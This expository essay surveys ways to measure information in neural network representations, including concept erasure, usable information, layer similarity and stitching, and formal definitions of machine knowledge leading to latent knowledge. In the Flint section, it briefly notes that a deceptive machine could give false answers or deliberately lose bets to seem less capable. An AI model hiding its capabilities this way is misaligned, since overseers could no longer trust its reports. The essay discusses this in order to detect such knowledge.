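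Guarding against stronger readers has proved difficult. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), every quadratic eraser tested backfired, whereas LEACE reliably made features harder to learn. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept, and a decoder that must rebuild the original state from that output and the concept. If both succeed perfectly, no reader can recover the concept and nothing else is lost. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender and profession are not independent in the biographies. On BERT's states, their method kept profession accuracy at 74% and brought gender accuracy to about 56%, close to chance, while the best rival kept profession accuracy at 61%. At the setting they report for Llama-3.2-1B,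 classifiers still identified gender about 63% of the time.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the state, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a state could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### Which reader?

An obvious objection to usable information is that the choice of V determines the answer. A linear reader can extract 0 bits about b XOR c from h1, while a small neural network can extract 1 bit, and nothing in h1 makes either answer the right one. Xu and colleagues reply that it is better to state such assumptions openly, and call this "a feature instead of a bug". Stating V makes results comparable, but doesn't settle which family to choose.

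A better reply is to choose V to match a reader we care about. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) did this for product listings on Etsy. They fine-tuned a Llama model to predict from each listing whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the agent's decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change.

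The natural reader of a hidden state is the rest of the network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) builds V from a fixed "head", the part of a model that turns a state into a prediction, and a set of simple maps that translate another representation into a form the head can read. The usable information that the head's own state adds to the other representation is the extra log loss when the head uses the best translation instead of its own state, or zero if the loss is no higher.

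The later layers of a language model can serve as the head. A trained probe may be a poor substitute for them because, as Garg notes, a model need not use the information that a probe can decode. The model's own later layers are therefore the right reader for predicting what it will do, while the strongest available probe is the right one for assessing what an attacker could extract.

### Limiting the reader's time

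Instead of choosing a type of model, one can limit how long a reader may compute. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do this to measure how much structure a dataset offers. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Usable information, by contrast, counts only how well a rule predicts and ignores how long the rule is.

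The table gives these measures for strings of n bits, with a time limit polynomial in n. The last row assumes a secure pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| n fair coin tosses | n | about n | small constant |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | small constant | small constant |
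| n pseudorandom bits from a k-bit seed | k | about n | almost constant |

A deterministic program can therefore turn k bits of apparent randomness into about n. Computation can also produce structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple updating rule. The models quickly learned the patterns one rule produced, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. They could not predict a second rule's output at all, so entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. Under a third rule, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more regularities, and epiplexity was high.

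Epiplexity can also describe the relation between a state and a label, because Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version in which a program predicts one variable from another. Their simplest estimate adds up how far the loss during training exceeds the final model's loss. Voita and Titov had already used nearly the same quantity to measure a probe's complexity, subtracting the final probe's loss from the length of the online code. Finzi and colleagues' simple estimate is only a heuristic. It is typically several times larger than the estimate from a more rigorous code, but the two usually rank datasets in a similar order.

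## How should the layers of a model be compared?

The criteria described so far can give conflicting comparisons of the same two layers. The table shows their results for h1 = (a, b, c) and h2 = (a, b XOR c) from the three-bit example, with three targets. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is for h1.

| Criterion | Target: whole input | Target: b | Target: b XOR c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | h1 finer | h1 finer | h1 finer |
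| Mutual information (bits) | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blackwell order | h1 above h2 | h1 above h2 | equivalent |
| Deficiency relative to the other layer | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Linearly usable information (bits) | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The partition does not depend on the target, so its row is the same for every target. The deficiency of h2 for the whole input is its reconstruction error, 0.5. Its deficiency for b is also 0.5, because h2 gives no information about b.

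h2 scores better than h1 only on the linearly usable information about b XOR c. It could never score better on the other criteria, because it is a function of h1.

In a transformer language model, different prompts almost surely have different states, so the layers tie on the first four criteria. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) divides a model's excess log loss into the information its representation has lost and the error of the head that turns the representation into a prediction. When every prompt has its own state, the first part is zero and all of the excess comes from the head. A useful comparison of layers therefore has to specify a reader of limited power. It also has to specify which states count as "the layer".

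### Which states form a chain?

Each layer's full array of states determines the next layer's, so the arrays form a chain. In models that process text from left to right, the first i columns of each array also form a chain, because no column depends on later ones.

The states at a single position do not form a chain. Suppose the first token of a prompt carries the bit b and the second carries the bit c. Before the first layer, the state at the second position determines c but gives no information about b XOR c. Attention can then copy b to the second position, and the MLP can compute b XOR c there. The second position has then gained one bit of information about b XOR c, although the two positions together held that information from the start.

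*InfoFlow* (2026) tracks which parts of the input can reach each position at each layer. In one experiment, a transformer learned to add the first three items of a sequence. The position that collected the answer divided all its attention equally among those three items, so its state gained information about exactly the items the task required.

Researchers often average the states over all positions to get one vector per text, and these averages don't form a chain either. Before the first layer, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, because both add up the same word and position vectors. After the first layer, the averages usually differ.

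*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimated how much the state at each position reveals about the token there. In a model trained to predict the next token, the estimate fell with depth. In a model trained to fill in masked words, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. A whole layer cannot regain information that an earlier layer lost, so the paper concludes that the extra information came from other positions. This kind of estimate has to treat similar states as equal, as do the binned estimates in the information bottleneck experiments.

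Information can also move from deep layers back to shallower ones, but only through the token that the model outputs, which becomes part of its next input (*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, 2026). With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits.

### How usable information changes with depth

Early comparisons of layers often took the score of a probe on the layer and subtracted the score of a baseline probe that saw only a word's initial embedding. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Conditional probing* that this penalises a layer for lacking information that the baseline already provides. Suppose the label is the pair (b, c), the baseline holds b, and the layer holds c. Each gives one bit about the label, so subtraction gives the layer a score of zero, even though the layer supplies exactly what the baseline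 lacks.

Their method gives one probe both the baseline B and the layer's state R, and gives another probe only the baseline. The difference in log loss estimates the conditional usable information,

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

In the example, this is one bit. They tested linear probes on ELMo, which has two layers above its word embeddings.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
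|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (bits) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation (bits) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Conditioning on the embedding removed half of the apparent drop in part-of-speech information, so that half had come from details about the word itself that the embedding also supplied. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in later layers, but the part not in the embedding persisted much deeper. For names and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend.

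Garg shows that conditional scores can still mislead when the data change. In the meta-analysis experiment, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest possible gain fell by about the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33. This matters less when two layers are tested on the same data, because the largest possible gain is then the same for both.

Linear probes improved steadily with depth in the image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, but that network had been trained on the same task the probes tested. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from a standard collection for text embeddings, covering classification, clustering and the reranking of search results. The models included transformers and Mamba, which processes text without attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better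 than the last, with improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the model's training objective.

They also link good middle layers to compression, which they measure by matrix-based entropy. To compute it, they take the matrix of inner products between states, scale its eigenvalues to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy of the scaled eigenvalues. This entropy is low when most of the variation lies in a few directions. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, the entropy of the states within a prompt dipped in the middle layers.

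Matrix-based entropy can dip without the model discarding information. If states vary equally in two directions, the entropy is 1 bit, and stretching one direction tenfold lowers it to 0.08 bits without merging any states. States at different points on one line through the origin have zero entropy, yet each input can be identified from its state. The bound that Skean and colleagues describe, in which this entropy limits the information about the input, therefore cannot hold in general.

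Skean and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rose through the last layer in four of five vision models. In the fifth, which predicts an image patch by patch as a language model predicts text, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. They therefore attribute this peak to that kind of training.

A much larger study complicates that explanation. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. They probed eight points inside each layer, such as the outputs of the attention step and of the MLP's activation function, and averaged the states over positions. On 18 image datasets, intermediate layers helped more when the images differed more from the models' training data. For instance, they helped with quick drawings even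 in models trained without patch-by-patch prediction. When probes were trained on clean pictures and tested on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse. Skean and colleagues' result for photographs may therefore reflect the test data as much as how the models were trained.

The choice of point within a layer also mattered. In vision models, the activations inside the MLP gave the best result for 64.8% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the layer's final output. Using the last layer's MLP activations recovered 42% of the gain available from the best point in the network. In language models, using the normalised state just before the MLP, 60% of the way through the network, recovered 86% of that gain.

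The team picked the best points using the test results themselves, so these gains are upper bounds. MLP activations also usually contain more numbers than a layer's output, so a linear probe on them has more weights, which may explain some of their advantage.

Other recent work finds that the best layer is later. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose in the early layers, dipped, and then recovered, usually peaking in the last few layers but not consistently in the final one. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) varied the layer that supplied token-level detail for document search, while keeping the final layer for the overall summary. One model scored best with its final layer, by more than 2.5 points. Another peaked at layer 20 of 28, only 0.06 points above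 its final layer.

These results show that the best layer depends on the task, the model's training, the positions used and the probe, so there is no general rule that middle layers are best.

### What similarity measures imply about decoding

Researchers also compare layers without choosing a task, by measuring how similarly the layers arrange a set of inputs. Put the states of M inputs into a matrix X, with one row per input, and subtract the average state. Do the same for another layer to get Y. The Procrustes distance is the smallest distance between the two sets of points after rotating or reflecting one of them:

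min over R of ‖X − YR‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the inner products between inputs in one layer with those in the other, and gives a score from 0 to 1.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several such measures describe how well linear readers of the two layers agree. Suppose a reader has to predict a list z of M target values, one per input, with a penalty on large weights or large outputs. The best prediction is K_X z, where

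K_X = X(aC + bI)⁻¹Xᵀ / M.

Here C is the covariance matrix of the states, and a and b set the two penalties. For a target z, the predictions made by readers of the two layers have overlap zᵀK_X K_Y z. Averaged over random targets with uncorrelated entries of variance 1, this overlap equals Tr(K_X K_Y), the sum of the diagonal entries of K_X K_Y. Dividing by ‖K_X‖‖K_Y‖ gives a score between 0 and 1. With a = 0 the score is linear CKA, and with b = 0 it is a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the states.

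With a = 1 and b above zero, the distance ‖K_X − K_Y‖ estimates GULP, a measure that Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) introduced in *GULP*. GULP limits the gap in performance on every linear task with this penalty, not only the average gap. For any target z of length 1, the two predictions differ by ‖(K_X − K_Y)z‖, which is at most ‖K_X − K_Y‖. GULP resembles deficiency in this respect, but it covers only linear readers.

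Two layers with the same partition can still score as completely dissimilar. The table compares h1 with three other representations of the eight equally likely inputs.

| Compared with h1 = (a, b, c) | Partition | CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, 10c) | same | 0.59 | 1 | 12.7 |
| (a XOR b, b XOR c, a XOR b XOR c) | same | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| h2 = (a, b XOR c) | coarser | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.4 |

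The second representation gives each input its own state, as h1 does, but none of its coordinates correlates with any coordinate of h1. No linear function of one therefore helps predict the coordinates of the other. By Procrustes distance, h2 is the closest of the three to h1, even though it is the only one that has lost information.

These scores need careful interpretation even as measures of linear decoding. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers is small, linear decoders of the two layers must agree closely on average. But when the layers differ slightly in many directions, the Procrustes distance can be large even though the average disagreement is small. The average is also taken over random targets, most of which are arbitrary labellings of the inputs that few real tasks resemble.

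A single input can dominate CKA as well. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes two identical representations. Moving one input's state in one of them brought CKA almost to zero, though the classes remained just as easy to separate.

### Stitching one layer to another

Stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's states. A researcher keeps both networks fixed and trains a small map, called a stitcher, from a layer of the first to a layer of the second. The remaining layers of the second network then make the prediction. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that stitched networks could perform well despite a large drop in CKA. Conversely, rotating a layer's states leaves CKA at 1 but usually ruins the predictions of the layers that follow.

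Almudévar and Ortega use usable information to connect stitching with similarity measures. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a target Y when neither adds information about Y to the other:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Representational similarity is functional similarity with the input X as the target. It therefore implies functional similarity for every task whose answer the input determines. However, two networks can be functionally similar on a task and still discard different details that are irrelevant to it.

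Their first theorem states that Z₁ makes Z₂ redundant for Y exactly when one can stitch Z₁ into the best head for Z₂ without increasing the log loss. Redundancy implies that such a stitcher exists, provided any stitcher is allowed. If Z₁ makes Z₂ redundant, one can imitate Z₂ by drawing one of its states with the right probabilities given Z₁, and always choosing the state with the lowest expected loss does at least as well as drawing at random.

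The other direction is false. Let Y be the majority of the three bits, with Z₁ = a and Z₂ = b. Each bit agrees with the majority three times in four, so the head for b works equally well when it receives a instead. Yet a and b together predict the majority better than either alone, so neither makes the other redundant. The proof wrongly infers from equally good predictions that the information is the same.

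Almudévar and Ortega keep the head fixed and limit the set of stitchers. They score functional similarity by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the original's in both directions and keeping the lower ratio. They score representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer's states that an allowed map can predict from the other's, again keeping the lower value of the two directions.

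Another of their theorems is that if two representations are functionally similar on a detailed task under such limits, they are also similar on any coarser version of it. This can fail too. Let Y be the pair (b, c). One representation reveals b nine times in ten and c otherwise, always indicating which bit it shows, and the other does the reverse. Both have a log loss of 1 bit, and each works with the other's head. But if the target is b alone, the first has a loss of 0.1 bits and the second 0.9. The theorem does hold for their original definition, because if Z₂ adds nothing about Y once Z₁ is known, it adds nothing about any function of Y.

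The experiments compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. For classifiers made of fully connected layers, CKA closely tracked the score for maps that rotate and rescale the states (R² = 0.94). On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups, layers almost always scored as more similar on the groups than on the classes. Layers whose states predicted each other almost perfectly also stitched well, but so did many other pairs.

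They did not test transformers. In a transformer language model, an unrestricted stitcher almost surely exists in both directions between the full arrays of any two layers, because no layer maps different prompts to the same array. Any asymmetry there would come from the limits on the stitcher.

A powerful stitcher can also hide differences between layers by solving part of the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this effect by stitching from a network with random weights. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that stitchers trained only on final predictions can rely on quirks of the second network, so it instead trains them to reproduce that network's internal states from the stitching point up to the layer before the output.

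### The same function from different representations

Low similarity between two networks' hidden layers does not show that the networks compute different functions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two linear layers, where the hidden state is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so one can transform the hidden state by Q and undo the change in the next layer. The representation (a, b, 10c) is an example. If the next layer divides its weight on the third coordinate by ten, the output stays the same, although CKA with the original is only 0.59.

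Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that solve a given task with the lowest possible error. In most of these solutions, the hidden states can be arranged in almost any way, and the researchers found one in which the states form the shape of an elephant. In their simulations, how well one network's states linearly predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

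The arrangement of hidden states is much more constrained if the weights must tolerate noise. Errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden states are large, and errors in W₁ do more damage when the weights in W₂ are large. The expected loss is lowest when the summed squared sizes of the hidden states and W₂, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², are smallest, where each column of X is one input. This fixes the inner products between hidden states, so solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data constrains the arrangement in this way. Two trained networks may therefore have similar representations because training favoured small or robust weights, rather than because the function required them.

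The same freedom exists in a nonlinear network. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

One response is to measure how much representations vary among networks that work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) creates variants of a model by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on a task. It then checks whether a variant's states are closer to those of its original than to those of a second model. The score is near 1 if the variant is not consistently closer to either model, and near 0 if it is always closer to its original.

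They tested this on hand-built transformers that checked whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Different algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with algorithms based on counting. On a task where language models had to work out who receives an object, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies of the models' components, which found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models.

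## What does it take for a machine's state to know a fact?

None of the comparisons between layers settles whether a particular state knows a particular fact. In the 1980s, computer scientists proposed a definition of machine knowledge that needs only blocks. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. It contrasts this with the usual view in AI at the time, that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence that states the fact, or other sentences that logically imply it. A thermostat stores no sentences, so by that standard it knows nothing, although its state depends reliably on the temperature.

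### A definition from blocks

In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), Fagin, Halpern and Vardi consider a system with an environment and several components. A global state specifies the state of the environment and the local state of every component. A component knows a fact in a global state s if the fact is true in every global state where the component has the same local state as in s.

The component's local state sorts the global states into blocks, just as a representation sorts inputs. Write B(s) for the block that contains s, and E for the set of global states in which the fact is true. The component knows the fact in the states

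K(E) = {s : B(s) ⊆ E}.

This set is the union of all the blocks that lie entirely inside E.

For example, let the global state be the three bits a, b and c, and let the component's local state be h2 = (a, b XOR c). If the bits are 000, the block is {000, 011}. The component knows that a is 0 and that b equals c. It does not know that b is 0, because b is 1 in 011.

The main rules of the logic S5 follow directly. Whatever a component knows is true, because s belongs to its own block B(s), so if B(s) lies inside E then s does too. A component that knows a fact also knows that it knows it (positive introspection), because K(E) is a union of blocks, so if it contains s, it contains all of B(s). A component that does not know a fact knows that it does not (negative introspection), because the global states outside K(E) also form a union of blocks. If a component knows E and knows that E implies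 F, it also knows F, because E and "E implies F" both hold at every state in B(s), so F does too.

A group of components can also know facts that no single member knows. Fagin and colleagues say that a group has implicit knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every global state where each member has the same local state as it does now. Suppose a second component has the local state r = (b, c). Neither component knows all three bits, but h2 and r together determine the input, so the pair has implicit knowledge of all three.

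Pooling never destroys knowledge in this sense, because intersecting blocks cannot make them larger. It can when a state makes a fact only probable. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) note in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* that a condition may be very likely given one component's state and very unlikely given the states of the others. The strict definition avoids this problem by allowing no exceptions, so in the earlier example, where y agrees with a nine times in ten, a component that stores a does not know y.

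S5 holds in every system of this kind, but some systems obey further laws. Suppose Alice is unsure whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows that it is, and if p is false, Bob does not know that it is. S5 allows this, but Fagin and colleagues show that it cannot happen if nobody forgets anything, Alice and Bob first observe the world independently, and the world does not affect their communication. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he does not know p, and she would deduce that it is false. But under these conditions, they cannot learn something by talking that neither of them has observed. So p must be true in every state compatible with what Alice knows, which means that she knows p after all.

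But if p is "the line from Alice to Bob works", Alice can reach this state of knowledge just by sending Bob a message that arrives. The third condition fails because whether p is true determines whether the message gets through. Fagin and colleagues prove that if any of the three conditions fails, S5 is the complete logic of knowledge. The first condition fails in the chain from h1 to h3, where later states lose distinctions present in earlier ones.

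### External knowledge and logical omniscience

Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external because a component cannot use it to answer questions. A designer can use it by surveying the possible global states and working out what a local state guarantees.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe a machine that stores a lower bound on the age of a person called Fred. If everyone aged 18 or over can vote, a stored bound of 20 carries the information that Fred can vote, even though the machine contains no sentence about voting. Infinitely many other statements also follow from the bound, such as that Fred is over 19 or over 18, but the machine does not have to store or derive any of them. The designer, or a compiler working from the designer's description, can do the reasoning in advance and build a simple circuit that keeps the stored value correct.

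The same feature means that every component knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. Each component also knows every fact that is true in all global states, so a thermostat knows every theorem of mathematics. Philosophers have long objected that S5 describes perfect reasoners rather than people. Fagin and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to external knowledge, because it was never meant to describe reasoning.

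That reply is sound, but it limits what we can learn about a language model from the definition. Different prompts almost surely produce different states at each layer, so each layer's state knows every fact that the prompt determines. If a prompt contains a 600-digit number, the state after the first layer already knows whether the number is prime. Whether a state knows a fact also depends on which global states the designer counts as possible. If Paris is the capital of France in all of them, even a state that never changes knows that it is.

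### The computer case and the rock

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. One answer he considers is that the region gains mutual information with its surroundings.

His first counterexample is a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and records its position. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's memory has high mutual information with the position. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case, where it can excite electrons or break chemical bonds. The microscopic state of the case may therefore contain as much information about the object's position as the memory does, yet we would hardly say the case knows where the object is.

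The second counterexample concerns self-knowledge. The mutual information between anything and itself equals its entropy, so by this measure a rock is a perfect map of itself. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws a circuit diagram is surely learning something, but this equality holds throughout, so the measure does not reflect the learning. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because knowledge must also be useful and accessible.

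One objection to the example of the computer case is that noise may hide the object's traces. As one commenter points out, the XOR of a bit with an independent fair coin toss carries no information about the bit. The traces left by one object could disappear in the same way among those left by everything else. Flint gives a better example in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). A go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course slightly and drives on, while saving all its sensor readings to a hard drive. The recording has high mutual information with the track, but the go-kart drives exactly as it would without the recording.

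Another commenter wanted to start with basic definitions and count any mutual information as knowledge. Know-how would be an object's ability to take part successfully in a pattern, as a screw does when it fits a threaded hole. Learning would be an increase in that ability. Information would be accessible for a goal if it made the object better at achieving that goal. Flint sympathised with starting simply, but replied that someone would still have to define a goal.

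In a comment on Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), duck_master also defended mutual information, provided that one states the level of description. A particle-by-particle description of a rock may contain traces of human affairs that are missing from a description of its visible features. The same commenter distinguished knowledge from actionable knowledge, which must have a form simple enough for an agent to act on. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes of what it observed, which are scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse, would have knowledge but not actionable knowledge. The two sides largely agree about the cases and differ over which property to call "knowledge". Usable information makes a similar distinction by limiting the reader.

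### Useful for every goal

Flint wants a stricter notion for a practical reason. He would worry if his robot vacuum cleaner had a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, and might switch it off. He would worry less if it had merely recorded some videos of people, even if someone could in principle derive such an understanding from them. He also wants to detect such understanding by inspecting the machine's internals, because a deceptive machine could give false answers or deliberately lose bets to seem less capable.

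This led Flint to the Blackwell order, which ranks one source above another only if the first is at least as good in every decision problem. A physical agent has limited storage, so it must keep some information and discard the rest. Flint suspects that knowledge has to do with keeping what is useful for the widest range of goals.

A commenter objected that any piece of information is useful under some utility function. Considering all goals therefore does not separate useful from useless information in the ordinary sense. One could restrict the utility functions or limit the agent's computation, but one could also add the same restrictions to Shannon's measures of information.

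This objection is serious for the robot vacuum, because any model of psychology that the robot computes from its videos is a garbling of those videos, so the Blackwell order never ranks the model above them. Defining a state as knowing a fact if it dominates a channel that reveals the fact brings back the original definition when the unknown is the whole input and the state is deterministic, since each block then only has to determine the fact. Flint found the Blackwell order only a little help, and he still could not determine whether a robot understood psychology or had merely recorded data.

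Flint also tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. Suppose a go-kart has planned for a right turn, and someone replaces it with a left turn at the last moment. The go-kart will do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, and this loss could measure how much it had learned about the track. A go-kart that only records its sensor readings would show no loss. But Flint rejected this definition because it fails when a ship sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate map of a coast. Nobody ever acts on the map, so by this definition the crew had no knowledge of the coast, although they clearly did.

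### Knowledge as a range of available policies

A definition by Garrabrant looks at what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. A policy p assigns an action p(x) to each possible environment x, and P is the set of policies available to the agent. A fact is a function φ that gives each environment a value, such as "blue" or "not blue" for the colour of the sky. For each value v, choose any policy p_v from P, and combine these choices into the conditional policy

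p(x) = p_φ(x)(x),

which follows, in each environment, the policy chosen for the value that φ has there. The agent knows φ if every conditional policy that one can build in this way is also in P.

Suppose the environment is the three bits and the agent can press a red or a green button. There are 2⁸ = 256 policies. An agent that sees only h2 has four possible observations, so it can follow only 2⁴ = 16 of them. It knows a, because if it follows one of its policies when a is 0 and another when a is 1, its action still depends only on a and b XOR c. It does not know b. Always pressing red and always pressing green are both available policies, but the agent cannot combine them into "red if b is 0, green if b is 1", because that requires different actions for 000 and 011, which it cannot tell apart.

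Garrabrant's definition also allows partial knowledge. If a fact can take the values 1 to 4, an agent may know only whether the value is odd or even. It may know the value in some environments and be uncertain in others, or it may know a related fact that usually has the same value. An agent that learns a fact between two actions can combine only policies that agree on the first action. If it learns the fact only by taking a particular first action, it can combine only policies that take that action.

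Having more options can reduce an agent's knowledge in this sense. Suppose an agent has time to work out either whether the value is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. With two buttons, it has four policies that depend at most on the first question and four that depend at most on the second. Always red and always green appear in both groups, so it has six policies. It does not know whether the value is odd, because it cannot carry out the policy "if odd, press red when the value is above 2 and green otherwise; if even, press green". An agent with only the first four policies does know whether the value is odd.

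### Why an agent cannot know its own action

If the agent is part of the environment, its own action is also a fact about the environment. Suppose there are at least two actions, a and b, and the agent could always take a or always take b. The conditional policy "take b if I take a, and take a if I take anything else" requires, in every environment, an action different from the one the agent takes. The agent cannot carry out this policy, so the policy is not in P, although it combines two policies that are. The agent therefore does not know its own action.

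The proof depends on what "could" means, and Garrabrant admits to being confused about that. The block definition gives the opposite answer. If a component's local state determines its action, the component knows the action, because it is the same throughout each block. The answers differ because the block definition treats the action as what one particular policy does, while in Garrabrant's argument the fact changes whenever the agent changes its policy.

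Garrabrant later addressed this dependence by separately defining what it means to observe an event. The agent's choice must not affect whether the event happens, and if the event does not happen, the choice must not affect anything the agent cares about. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a transparent box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent can see the box's contents but does not observe them in this sense, because the agent's choice affects them.

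### When the two definitions agree

The policy and partition definitions of knowledge are equivalent when the agent's choice does not affect the facts in question. If the agent has at least two actions and can use any policy that depends only on a representation h(x), then it knows a fact φ exactly when the partition of φ is the same as that of h or coarser.

First suppose that φ is constant on each block of h. For two inputs in the same block, any conditional policy follows the same chosen policy, which takes the same action on both because it depends only on h. The conditional policy therefore also depends only on h, so it is available.

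Now suppose that some block contains inputs x and x′ where φ differs. Let the conditional policy follow "always red" when φ has its value at x, and "always green" otherwise. Both of these constant policies are available, but the conditional policy takes different actions at x and x′. It is therefore not a function of h, so the agent does not know φ.

In the terms of Fagin and colleagues, the agent knows φ in this sense exactly when, for every input, the state knows which value φ has. A comment by johnswentworth on Flint's essay describes the same set of policies from an economist's point of view. A medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way. A piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind lets him treat them differently.

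The theorem needs at least two actions, because an agent with only one possible action has only one policy. Every conditional policy is then that same policy, so the agent trivially knows every fact.

### What a limited agent knows

The equivalence fails when the agent cannot use every function of its state. Suppose the state is r = (b, c), where b and c are bits, and the agent presses red if a weighted sum of b and c exceeds a threshold and the other button otherwise. Such a rule can produce 14 of the 16 ways to assign two buttons to the four states, all except b XOR c and its opposite.

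This agent cannot act on b XOR c, although its state determines it. By Garrabrant's definition, it does not know b either. If it follows "press red if c is 1" when b is 0, and "press red if c is 0" when b is 1, the result is b XOR c, which is unavailable. In fact, it knows no fact that varies between inputs. For each value of such a fact, some available policy agrees with b XOR c on all the inputs with that value, and combining these policies gives b XOR c. (If the state does not determine the fact, the earlier argument with "always red" and "always green" applies.)

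Yet the agent can easily press red exactly when b is 1. Garrabrant's definition is too strict to measure accessibility here because it requires the agent to combine the fact with everything else it can do. For a fact with two values, a weaker test is whether some available policy takes one action for the first value and another for the second. The agent passes this test for b and for c, but fails it for b XOR c. Linearly usable information gives the same result.

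Garrabrant's definition works better with some restrictions on the available policies. One such restriction allows exactly the policies that a fast program can compute from the state, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Among facts with finitely many values, the agent then knows exactly those that a fast program can compute from the state. If such a program exists, the agent can run it and then follow the policy chosen for that value, and the whole procedure is still fast. If none exists, there is some value v that no fast program can recognise, so the conditional policy "red for v, green otherwise" is unavailable.

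An agent with this restriction need not be logically omniscient. Suppose its state contains two whole numbers n and k, and the fact is whether n has a factor between 2 and k. The state determines the answer, but a fast program for this question would give a fast way to factor n, by repeatedly halving the range that could contain its smallest factor. If no fast method of factoring exists, the agent does not know the answer.

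## Can latent knowledge in language models be defined and measured this way?

An agent limited to fast programs need not know everything that its state determines. Latent knowledge is what a model's internal state holds about a question, whether or not the model's output reveals it. A definition of latent knowledge needs a limit like this. Without one, the state almost surely counts as knowing every fact that the prompt determines, even in an untrained network. This includes whether a statement in the prompt is true, provided its truth does not depend on when or where someone reads it.

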